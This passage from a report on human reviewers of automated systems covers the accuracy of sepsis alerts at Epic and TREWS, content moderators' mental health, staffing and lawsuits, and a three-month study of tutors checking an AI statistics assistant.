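Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They measured how often the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Epic's own tests had found 0.83 to 0.86, so the independent results support the company on this measure.

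Most of the model's alerts can still be false because sepsis is rare, just as most overrides in the staffing calculation were wrong because errors were rare. At one of the four health systems, about 18 in every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, the model would flag about 11 of those 18. It would also flag about 4 per cent of the other 982 patients, or 39 people, so only about one in five flagged patients would have sepsis.

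Across the four systems, the positive predictive value was between 13 and 26 per cent. Those figures count each patient once, but staff receive each alert separately. If every score above the threshold raised an alert, staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a positive predictive value of 14.5 per cent for the second version, or about six false alerts for each true one.

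The second version's warnings seem to come earlier. When it correctly flagged a patient, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. But the test left out 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because they began in the first hour before a blood count was available. The study's definition of sepsis also required antibiotics and a culture. A doctor may order these because of an alert, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct.

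Hospitals may accept many false alerts because delaying sepsis treatment is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality. Epic reported that, as of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version of its sepsis model and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

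### When Michigan paused its alerts

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts after nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan. Between the third week before each hospital's first Covid-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

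The nurses' complaint therefore matched the logs. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, which may have been no lower than before, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Even correct alerts can overwhelm staff if there are too many, especially during an epidemic. An employer that sets a reviewer's caseload when it installs the software should expect the number of flagged cases to change with circumstances, even without any change to the software.

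Individual nurses could dismiss alerts, but stopping them required a decision by the health system. After the pause, the University of Michigan resumed using the original version of the software before taking part in the test of its successor. The successor's positive predictive value was lowest at Michigan.

### TREWS and the clinicians who answered it

Johns Hopkins developed another sepsis system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and used it at five hospitals in and around Maryland. When TREWS flags a patient, a doctor or other senior clinician can open the alert and enter whether she thinks the patient has sepsis, so the log records her opinion as well as the fact that she opened the alert.

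*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts across 469,419 hospital visits over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of them, 73 per cent within three hours. With most other systems, either users typically respond to 6 to 45 per cent of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff to answer them.

One reason may be that clinicians saw so few alerts. The 1,965 people who evaluated at least one averaged about 14 evaluations each over two years, whereas the typical clinician in Ancker's study received more than 5,000 alerts in one year. Even with TREWS, clinicians were less likely to answer within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. This supports the overload explanation and suggests that workload matters when researchers measure it over a day instead of a year.

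The published counts, unlike the Cigna and Uber records, can also be used to compare responses to true and false alerts. Clinicians confirmed 71 per cent of the alerts they evaluated for patients whose records later showed sepsis, and about 25 per cent for other patients. The difference shows that they were using their judgment, but they also wrongly dismissed 29 per cent of the true alerts. These figures are approximate because records identify sepsis imperfectly, and some patients may not yet have had it when the clinician answered.

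Patients with sepsis received antibiotics sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Their median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than for patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed or did not answer in time, after adjustment for other differences. Part of that gap comes from how the groups were defined, because a clinician who dismisses an alert is unlikely to order antibiotics for sepsis. When the researchers compared patients whose alerts a clinician evaluated within three hours, whether confirmed or dismissed, with patients whose alerts no one evaluated in that time, the gap shrank to 1.12 hours.

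That smaller figure may still exaggerate the benefit. Clinicians more often dismissed alerts about patients without the usual symptoms, and such patients are harder to diagnose with or without software. Prompt answers may also have been more common on wards that were better staffed or generally faster.

The same uncertainty applies to survival. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes a prospective multisite trial in which TREWS was associated with lower mortality from sepsis and shorter organ failure. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classifies it as a cohort study, meaning researchers observed patients without randomly assigning them to care with or without the system. The result is encouraging, but without random assignment it can't show that the alerts saved lives.

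A randomised trial in Thailand gives stronger evidence, but only that alerts speed up treatment. About 68 per cent of sepsis patients in the group with machine-learning alerts received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 per cent in the group with standard care. The trial tested a different system, and giving antibiotics faster does not guarantee better survival.

### False alerts for each true case

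The number of false alerts per true alert is the share of alerts that were wrong divided by the share that were right. The table gives this ratio for flagged patients, counting each hospital visit once.

| System | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis | False for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 33 per cent | 12 per cent | 7.3 |
| Epic version 1, four health systems | 60 per cent | 7–14 per cent | 6.1–13.3 |
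| Epic version 2, four health systems | 60 per cent | 13–26 per cent | 2.8–6.7 |
| TREWS, five hospitals | 82 per cent | 25 per cent | 2.9 |

The studies defined sepsis differently, so the table is only a rough guide. For the rows covering four health systems, the researchers set the threshold to catch 60 per cent of cases, but hospitals may choose a different one. The TREWS figure is based on the later diagnosis in patients' records. At the time, clinicians judged 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated to be right, dismissing about 1.6 for each one they confirmed.

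On these figures, TREWS is about as precise as Epic's second version at its best sites, and it finds a larger share of cases. Yet *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, compared with 89 per cent for TREWS. The commentary attributes much of the difference to nurses and doctors having helped design TREWS, but notes that the two systems also differ in their data, definitions and institutional support.

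Henry and colleagues' interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at one of the TREWS hospitals offer some support for that view. Clinicians could question the developers and ask for changes. In response to their feedback, the developers delayed each alert until there were signs of organ trouble that a doctor could verify, which gave staff somewhat less warning. Adoption was already high at that hospital, so the interviews don't show whether the same approach would get clinicians to use an unpopular system.

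### What fewer alerts achieve

If clinicians dismiss alerts because so many are unhelpful, removing the unhelpful ones should make them take the rest more seriously. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study at a children's hospital, where pharmacists overrode 93 per cent of drug alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86 per cent afterwards. The share they accepted doubled from 7 to 14 per cent.

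The acceptance rate could have risen without anyone reading the alerts more carefully. Suppose pharmacists accept 7 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They still accept the same 7, so the acceptance rate rises from 7 to 14 per cent. The change would spare them 50 interruptions but prevent no additional errors. To find out whether attention has improved, a hospital would have to compare how pharmacists responded to the same kinds of dangerous prescription before and after the change.

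Hospitals can estimate what they would lose by silencing repeated alerts. In Ancker's data, clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode 99.9 per cent of its repeats, so silencing the repeats would lose about one accepted alert for every thousand silenced. Clinicians later accepted about 12 per cent of the reminders they had first dismissed. A hospital might therefore keep some repeated reminders but silence repeated drug alerts, though even a rare acceptance of a drug alert could matter if it prevents a serious reaction.

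Hospitals can suppress further sepsis alerts about a patient for a fixed period, so clinicians don't have to answer the same warning every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour suppression period for the second version of Epic's sepsis model. This substantially reduced the number of alerts, but their positive predictive value remained low, meaning that most of the remaining alerts were still false.

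Hospitals can also rank alerts by severity and interrupt clinicians only for the most serious ones, much as process plants try to prevent alarm floods. Poly and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by potential harm and cite research suggesting that "hard stops", which block a prescription, can reduce inappropriate overrides if hospitals use them sparingly. Their review compares override rates and does not test a tiered system. A hospital that introduced a tiered system would need to check that clinicians don't start to assume a prescription is safe because no alert interrupted them.

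### Whether alerts exhaust people or drive them away

Override studies measure what clinicians do with alerts, not how tired they are, although the term "alert fatigue" suggests tiredness. A doctor who immediately dismisses every drug alert may be no more tired than one who never receives any. To link alerts to burnout or turnover, researchers would have to track the same clinicians' alerts, health and careers, which the override and sepsis studies above did not do.

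Clinicians' reports suggest that alerts do burden them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed nursing research on patients who wear sensors, including 48 studies of alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Frequent false alarms added to the workload and interrupted staff, who sometimes ignored alarms or deliberately disabled them because of fatigue. The alerts were about vital signs and didn't necessarily involve AI predictions, and alarm fatigue isn't the same as burnout.

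*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reports interviews in which clinicians complained about alerts that came at the wrong moment or were irrelevant to their role. But some felt less fatigue when alerts were poor. One explained that staff did not rely on their system's alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved". An employer that surveys staff only about fatigue might therefore conclude that a poor alert system is working well.

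Alerts can also make work easier. Several of the clinicians Henry and colleagues interviewed valued TREWS as a "second pair of eyes", and one doctor welcomed anything that reduced the mental load. The hospital's previous sepsis alert, which followed simple rules, had irritated staff by repeatedly flagging patients they had already assessed. The hospital switched it off after introducing TREWS. Whether an alert is a burden seems to depend on its usefulness and timing, as well as on the total number of alerts.

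Matching alert logs with burnout surveys would help show whether alerts contribute to burnout, but a simple correlation would be hard to interpret. Doctors with sicker patients receive more alerts and also have harder jobs, so they might burn out more often even if the alerts were harmless. Inbox messages are a separate burden because a patient's question may need a written reply, while a clinician can dismiss most alerts with a click. If a study counted both together, an employer couldn't tell which to reduce.

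Michigan's pause was a chance to see whether nurses felt or worked better without the alerts, but the published analysis counted only alerts and patients. A hospital could learn more by turning off low-value alerts on some wards a few months before others, in random order, and measuring staff burnout, transfer requests and resignations on all of them.

### Why a clinician is not a typical reviewer

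Clinicians have a licence, a duty of care and years of training in the judgment that the software is meant to support, whereas the benefits official may have learned her job from the software's proposals. Some of the clinicians interviewed about TREWS feared a similar reliance on software, in which colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves and follow a tool's instructions.

Answering alerts is also a small part of clinicians' work. Ancker's typical clinician received about 5,000 alerts in a year, which would take about 14 hours to answer at ten seconds each. No hospital would create a post for that, and a doctor is unlikely to choose or leave her career because of it. But the alerts interrupt visits that have another purpose, so a few seconds spent on one can disrupt a clinician's work more than the same time spent on a file in a queue. A full-time reviewer isn't interrupted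 in this way, but she also has no patients to treat between alerts, so whether she finds her job worthwhile or tedious may depend entirely on the checking.

The most important difference may be that clinicians can see the patient. A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert can touch the patient's skin, ask how she feels and order a blood test. The participants in the heart-sound trial could not do any of this. In the interviews, clinicians stressed that examining the patient gave them information the software lacked, and an emergency doctor said the software "can't help you with what it can't see".

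A hospital that moves its alerts to a central team gives up part of this advantage, because even licensed clinicians can't fully make up for being unable to see the patient. The team could answer faster and spare ward staff many interruptions, but its members would spend most of the day checking a screen, perhaps calling the bedside when in doubt.

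## Content moderators' health, turnover and lawsuits

Commercial content moderators spend their whole day on flagged cases, as a central team answering hospital alerts would. They decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules or the law, and some of what they see is violent or abusive. Researchers have surveyed their mental health, and moderators in several countries have sued over it. These surveys and lawsuits provide evidence about harm to reviewers that decision logs and alert records can't.

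### The part of moderation that the law requires

Moderators review material that users or software have flagged as potentially harmful. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that they often have about 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift. At 30 seconds each, a moderator can make 720 decisions in six productive hours. Making 2,000 in that time leaves about 11 seconds for each. Many employers also set accuracy targets and re-check a sample of each moderator's decisions. Much of the material is banal, such as spam, but the rest can include hate speech, violence and the sexual abuse of children.

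Platforms often outsource the work. The platform then writes the rules, while a contractor hires, pays and dismisses the people who apply them.

Most of this work is ordinary moderation, which a platform can largely leave to software. Human involvement becomes mandatory when a user complains about a decision, because Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise the outcome. People who handle complaints may see the same disturbing material as those who handle new posts, and the health surveys don't separate the two groups.

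Ordinary moderation can still resemble legally required review. A moderator who confirms software's proposal to remove a video does much the same job as a benefits official who confirms an automated refusal. But if a user reported the video, there may be no automated decision to check.

### Symptoms among working moderators

Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms that follow exposure to other people's suffering, including through images and text. Researchers have documented it in police officers and social workers, among others. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024) describe one case in a content moderator in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*. A 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history came to their Barcelona clinic in 2022 after five years in the job, during which she had seen sexual assaults and paedophilia. For a year she had suffered daily panic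 attacks, nightmares, intrusive images of what she had seen and an intense fear for her son's safety. The psychiatrists diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Therapy and an antidepressant helped somewhat, but most of her symptoms persisted.

The match between her symptoms and the material makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. But a single patient can't show how many moderators become ill.

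Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. Nearly two-thirds were in Asia, and their average age was about 30. The main measure was the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning over the past week, scored from 0 to 40 in total. The survey repeated questions from two earlier studies in which the same research group had collected anonymous responses online.

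| | Earlier online sample | 2025 company sample |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6 per cent | 24.4 per cent |
| CORE-10 score of 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression | 47.6 per cent | 33.8 per cent |
| Low wellbeing on a separate scale | 27.4 per cent | 28.8 per cent |
| Average time in the role | 52 months | 21 months |
| Largest regional group | Europe | Asia |

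These figures come from questionnaire scores, not diagnoses, so they don't show that a third or half of moderators have depression. The survey didn't measure burnout. It included a scale for secondary trauma, but no threshold for estimating what share of moderators had the condition. Scores on that scale correlated strongly with general distress (0.77), perhaps because the scale includes statements such as "I often feel sad".

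### Who answered and who had already left

Nobody knows who saw the link to the earlier online survey. Moderators whom the work had harmed may have been more likely to answer, and some respondents may never have been moderators. The company survey largely solves this problem. About 40 people on the team didn't respond, so the team's true rate of moderate to severe distress at the time of the survey should lie between about 20 per cent, if none of them had it, and about 40 per cent, if all of them did.

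Distress was less common in the company sample than in the online one. Distressed people may have been more likely to answer the online survey, but the company's moderators were also younger, mostly male and newer to the job, which could have contributed to the difference.

Neither survey had a comparison group. Spence and DeMarco cite other research in which adults in the general population averaged 4.7 points on the CORE-10, compared with 10.7 for the moderators, and 17.2 per cent of students had moderate to severe distress. Students are closer to the moderators in age, and the gap in distress between students and moderators is fairly small. But most of the moderators worked in Asia, where people may report distress differently, so neither group is a close match for them.

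Customer support staff at the same company would be a better comparison. Of the 160 moderators surveyed, 89 had moved from customer support, and half of these said the move had improved their wellbeing. This suggests that moderation is not always worse than other screen work. Spence and DeMarco suggest that the company's support service, which was tailored to moderators' work, may explain the result. People who felt much worse after the move may also have left before the survey.

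Such departures could distort all these figures. If 30 of 100 recruits become ill and 20 of those leave, along with 20 of the healthy ones, a survey of the remaining 60 would find ten ill people, a rate of 17 per cent, although 30 per cent of recruits became ill. The woman in Barcelona, whose illness interfered with her ability to work, would be counted in a survey only if she had still been at work. Surveys can also overstate the rate, if healthy people leave for better jobs and ill people can't.

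A study that follows recruits from their first day, including those who leave, would avoid this problem. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, but all of them took part in resilience training.

### Distressing content, coping and counselling

About 29 per cent of the company's moderators saw distressing content every day. They scored roughly 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and almost nine points higher on the secondary trauma scale, which runs from 17 to 85.

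Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, in which a larger dose has a larger effect. But moderators who saw distressing content weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often or never, so harm seems to begin somewhere between weekly and daily exposure instead of rising steadily.

The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the survey asked how often people saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already anxious may find more of the same queue distressing. Employers could answer this objection by using their logs to count what each moderator viewed.

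The survey also found that moderators who planned and acted to deal with the source of their stress were less distressed, while those who relied on denial, alcohol or other ways of avoiding it were more distressed. Spence and DeMarco conclude that training in problem-solving might help. But how much moderators can do about a problem depends partly on the job. They can't prevent the next video from appearing, and a moderator whose employer lets her switch queues may score well on problem-solving because she has an option that others lack.

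About two-thirds of the moderators had used the company's wellbeing service. They had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who hadn't, but their distress was not significantly lower. Most moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued, which may help to retain staff even if it doesn't resolve their symptoms. The 31 per cent who had at least some concern about its confidentiality were markedly more distressed. Fear of exposure may add to their distress, or people with serious symptoms may have more reason to worry about who finds out.

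### How long moderators stay

There are few published figures on how many moderators resign, but the company survey allows a rough estimate of how many leave. About 46 per cent of its moderators had been in the role for a year or less, and 24 per cent for more than two years. By the formula from the staffing calculation, 46 per cent corresponds to a constant leaving rate of about 62 per cent a year. At that rate, 29 per cent would have more than two years' service, fairly close to the 24 per cent in the survey.

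This estimate would be too high if the team had recently grown, since growth also adds new people. It also counts promotions and dismissals as departures. But if it is roughly right, the company replaces more than half of its moderators a year, compared with the 40 per cent assumed for the benefits agency.

Moderators in the earlier online sample had been in the role for more than four years on average. Some employers may keep moderators much longer, or long-serving moderators may have been more likely to see the survey and answer it.

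None of this shows that people leave because the work harms them. Spence and DeMarco cite research finding that some unpaid moderators of online communities quit because of burnout from the workload and harmful content. Unlike these volunteers, paid moderators would lose income by quitting, so they may stay despite having the same symptoms.

### Moderator numbers in platform reports

The largest platforms must publish data on their moderation twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). These reports include staff numbers, which have fallen sharply at two companies.

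TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Euronews, 2024). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, about 41 per cent fewer (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). Meta's count of EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, according to the e-commerce newsletter writer Drecksler (2026), who links the cut to Meta's plan to shift the work to AI.

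These headcounts don't measure turnover. A company can shrink by dismissing people or by not replacing those who resign, and the totals don't distinguish between the two. Many people can also leave while the total barely changes. TikTok gained 64 moderators in the first half of 2026, which could mean that 64 joined and nobody left, or that 1,064 joined and 1,000 left. For mandated review, a regulator would learn more from the number of people who joined and left than from the headcount.

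The reports also contain little information about workload. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review. The other 6 million or so come to roughly 13 per moderator per working day, which would take less than seven minutes at 30 seconds each. Moderators must therefore spend most of their time on other work, such as comments, complaints and posts they decide to leave up, so the number of removals per moderator badly underestimates how much each has to review.

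Totals also obscure how small some teams are. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, eight for Croatian, who also handled Serbian posts, and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. INACH, a network of organisations that monitor online hate, compared reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube and found similarly limited capacity for smaller languages. By the staffing calculation, keeping one seat filled around the clock takes seven people, so TikTok's six Estonian-language moderators could not have provided constant cover. If one of them resigned, the team would lose a sixth of its capacity until TikTok found another Estonian speaker.

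The figures come from the platforms themselves. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) audited the first reports in a common EU format, which covered the second half of 2025, and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight social media platforms it examined. Its main analyses didn't cover staff numbers, so the staffing data may be better or worse than the rest. Meta (2025) acknowledged in its report on Facebook that it could not always separate Facebook's data from those of its other services, so adding up its platforms' figures may count some people twice.

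### When a contract ends

Outsourced moderators can lose their jobs all at once. Resignations usually come one at a time, so an employer can train replacements while the rest of the team keeps working. Telus, a Canadian company, had moderated Meta's platforms from Barcelona since 2018. In 2025 it laid off 2,062 people there, citing the end of its contract with Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

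Losing an entire workforce at once removes all the experienced people, even though it equals annual turnover of only about 14 per cent when spread over seven years. Someone in the Barcelona office knew how Catalan or Hebrew slang confused the software, and a new contractor's staff would have to learn it again. A deployer that outsources its reviewers and changes contractor every few years would lose the same kind of knowledge, even if few reviewers resigned.

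The other large layoff, at Sama in Nairobi, mostly concerned work other than content moderation. Sama moderated Facebook posts from 2019 to 2023 and then stopped offering moderation. According to the Associated Press (2026), it continued to provide Meta with services such as labelling data to train AI systems. In April 2026 it announced that it would lay off 1,108 people because Meta had ended a major contract. Data labellers may also see disturbing material, but they don't decide whether a post stays online, so counting these 1,108 people as moderators who left would greatly overstate turnover in moderation.

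Telus and Sama laid off moderators who were still willing to do the work, at least for the wages, so neither layoff shows that moderators found it unbearable. Layoffs do affect recruitment, however, because an applicant who expects the contract to end soon has less reason to learn the job well or turn down other work.

### The lawsuits

In 2020 Facebook settled a US lawsuit in which moderators accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. The settlement gave them a remedy, but no court decided whether the work had caused their injuries.

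The dispute in Kenya has run much longer. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. According to TRT World, he alleges poor working conditions, irregular pay and dismissal for trying to form a union. A second group sued in March 2023. It had 43 members at first, according to Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026), and about 185 in later reports. They object to their dismissal by Sama and allege that a blacklist kept them out of the same jobs at Majorel, the contractor that took over. They also want compensation for low pay and damage to their mental health. The Associated Press puts their claim at $1.6 billion.

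Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the cases because it had no activities in the country and didn't employ the moderators. The labour court rejected that argument in April 2023, and settlement talks failed that October. On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal agreed that Meta could face trial in Kenya. It also overturned an order that would have suspended the dismissals and kept the moderators on the payroll. The court did not decide whether Meta or Sama had harmed the moderators.

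The moderators have filed medical diagnoses with the court. These may support the claims of those diagnosed, but they can't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general, because people with serious symptoms have more reason to join a lawsuit. The diagnoses also came after the moderators had been dismissed and lost their income, which could have made their symptoms worse. To show that the content caused an illness, a doctor would ideally compare a moderator's health before, during and after the job.

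allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the court postponed a ruling the moderators had expected on 12 February 2026. In April the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to appear for cross-examination about a statement she had made on the company's behalf. The order was a step in gathering evidence and did not decide any of the moderators' claims, although allAfrica described it as a ruling in their favour. The case was before the labour court again on 19 October 2026, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) notes that the court has not yet established whether the allegations are true.

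More than four years have passed since Motaung sued. One petitioner told allAfrica that the group was receiving no mental health care and that most of them were getting worse. Lawsuits this slow can't do much for people who are ill now, and an employer that expects years of delay has less reason to prevent the harm.

Kenya may also change who can be held responsible. According to Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026), an outsourcing bill would make contractors such as Sama responsible for workers' claims and in effect free clients such as Meta from them. Business groups had argued for largely this arrangement, while technology workers wanted companies that control or benefit from their work to be held responsible too. The National Assembly passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and Business Day reported in September that it awaited the president's assent.

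Others have sued in the meantime. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that an employee in a new Kenyan case accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not obey. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that The Oversight Lab, a rights group, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing in November 2026.

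In a case reported in 2024, a Spanish court ruled that a moderator's mental illness resulted from his work. The ruling is stronger evidence than a settlement or an allegation, though it concerns only one person.

In a second Spanish dispute, over jobs and pay, the union FIST asked a Barcelona court in September 2026 to cancel the Telus layoffs and reinstate the staff. It says the layoffs were retaliation and that more than half of the staff had already taken legal action because their wages depended on their working language. Some had also sued over the psychological effects of violent content. The larger unions had agreed to the redundancy package. The court had not ruled by mid-September.

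### How the companies have answered

The companies dispute both the conditions and their responsibility for them. Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. It called Motaung's allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to openDemocracy's *Facebook lawsuit in Kenya could affect Big Tech accountability across Africa*. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained counsellors on site, and that independent auditors regularly check the contractors.

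In Kenya, Meta has also argued that Sama, not Meta, hired and dismissed the moderators. In Barcelona, lawyers for Meta and Telus gave economic reasons for the layoffs, and Meta's lawyer called the relationship between the two companies purely commercial.

Some of these answers could be true even if the complaints are too. A wage can be four times the legal minimum and still be low for the work. A company can offer unlimited counselling but leave moderators no time to use it, and the Kenyan moderators say they watched disturbing videos for hours without enough access to counsellors. Attendance records and the time moderators had free for counselling would be better evidence of access than a description of the service.

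Meta's two positions are harder to reconcile. If a company sets requirements for pay and counselling and has auditors check that they are met, it has some control over working conditions, even if it never signs an employment contract. Courts have to decide how much control makes a company legally responsible, though the Kenyan bill may settle the question in Meta's favour.

### Which harms credit and benefits reviewers would face

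Moderators may suffer from what they see, how fast they must decide, insecure jobs and having to keep silent. These often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much harm each does.

The survey gives the best evidence on the effects of disturbing content, but even there such content probably doesn't fully explain moderators' distress. Its averages imply that moderators who did not see distressing material every day averaged roughly 9 on the CORE-10. That is within the scale's range for people who are healthy or mildly distressed, but about twice the average for the general population. Age, region and pace of work could contribute to the difference.

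Most reviewers of credit decisions will never see such content. A benefits official may read about domestic violence in a housing application, but probably not every day, and the survey found higher distress only among moderators with daily exposure. Reviewers of police risk scores or child welfare reports, and people who handle complaints about removed posts, are much more likely to experience secondary traumatic stress. Blurring images would help only those who are distressed by images.

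People who review automated decisions are far more likely to share moderators' pace than their exposure to disturbing material. A benefits official with forty seconds per file has little more time than a moderator, and her files are longer. But Spence and DeMarco did not compare moderators who had ten seconds with those who had thirty, so their survey can't show how much of the distress comes from speed. An employer whose files contain nothing disturbing still can't conclude that fast review is harmless.

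Moderators in Kenya have objected to non-disclosure agreements, which can keep people from discussing a bad day with family or warning applicants about the job. Secrecy can also divide colleagues. In February 2026 Swedish media reported that Kenyan data labellers at Sama had seen private footage from Meta's camera glasses. When Sama lost its contract, some staff blamed whoever had spoken to the press, according to PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*, although Sama's management never linked the loss to the reports.

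Reviewers of credit or benefits cases must also protect applicants' data, but this needn't stop them from discussing cases with colleagues or complaining about their quotas. Secrecy would become a problem if an employer also treated its software's errors as confidential, because telling someone about a repeated mistake is one of the few useful things a reviewer can do about it. Workers anywhere, including in a benefits office, could worry about whether counselling is confidential.

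A reviewer's job security depends on who employs her. A permanent official in a city benefits office has little reason to fear losing her job because a client cancels a contract. A bank that sends its loan reviews to an outside firm could put reviewers in much the same position as Meta's moderators in Nairobi or Barcelona. PressAfrik reports that Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions, gave Sama, which employed Meta's moderators in Nairobi, 3 points out of 10.

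If the bank outsourced the reviews, the AI Act would still require it to give the reviewers the necessary training and support, once that duty applies. But the Act doesn't make the bank their employer or entitle them to keep their jobs. If the contractor's reviewers become ill after two years, the bank can replace the contractor, and the reviewers, their next employer or the health service will bear the cost. The bank would have a stronger reason to care about the reviewers' health if its contract made it pay for their sick leave and for training their replacements.

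## Long-term studies of people who oversee AI at work

The surveys of content moderators can't separate the effects of disturbing material from the effects of reviewing itself. For three months, Faas and colleagues followed eight people who reviewed harmless material, namely students' conversations with an AI assistant about statistics exercises.

### Three months with eight tutors

The reviewers were tutors on a university statistics course in which 159 students used the assistant. Besides teaching weekly classes and marking exercises, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. That minimum comes to 480 reviews for the whole team over twelve weeks. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so tutors could meet the minimum without reading most of them. Tutors saw conversations only afterwards, so they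 couldn't correct an answer before a student read it.

One researcher observed twelve weekly staff meetings without taking part. The tutors noted their experiences and sorted them into themes in two workshops, held after six and twelve weeks. They also filled in four questionnaires about the checking and the rest of their job. The researchers did not help run the course, which made it easier for tutors to complain. Only eight people answered the questionnaires, so the scores can do little more than illustrate what the tutors said.

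Tutors found the amount of checking manageable and had enough freedom in how they did it, but by the second workshop all eight described it as repetitive. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job is to help students. The tutors brought up the checking less and less in the weekly meetings.

Practice didn't make most of the tutors feel more competent either. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one tutor's sense of mastery rose, and some tutors' fell. They couldn't tell whether their comments affected the assistant. For most of the course the comments had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them influence what students saw.

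That caution was partly justified, because the tutors contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. One tutor realised that something had seemed like a problem in one conversation and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can't solve this, because someone in charge has to decide what the assistant should do. A benefits official can look up the income limit, but she would have the same difficulty judging a proposal to investigate an applicant if nobody had told her how much suspicion justifies an investigation.

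### What the interface changes fixed

In the ninth week the researchers introduced six changes, based on the first workshop and on the SMART model of good work.

| Change | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors pick conversations by features such as length | Seven tutors valued the choice, but the work remained repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post conversations for colleagues to discuss | A sense of community among tutors |
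| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student | More direct influence, but little connection, since students were anonymous and couldn't reply |
| Revised assistant | Changed the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments | A clearer purpose, but no visible effect from new comments |

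After the changes, the sense of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. Although tutors were enthusiastic about peer sharing, all but one rated how connected the work made them feel the same as or lower than before. Faas and colleagues suspect that a little contact made tutors more aware of how little they had.

The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks and received all the changes at once, and there was no comparison group. It is therefore impossible to tell which change helped, or whether the improvement would have lasted once the interface was no longer new. Tutors also rated the work as somewhat less tolerable towards the end, but they were students themselves, and their other work was probably increasing too.

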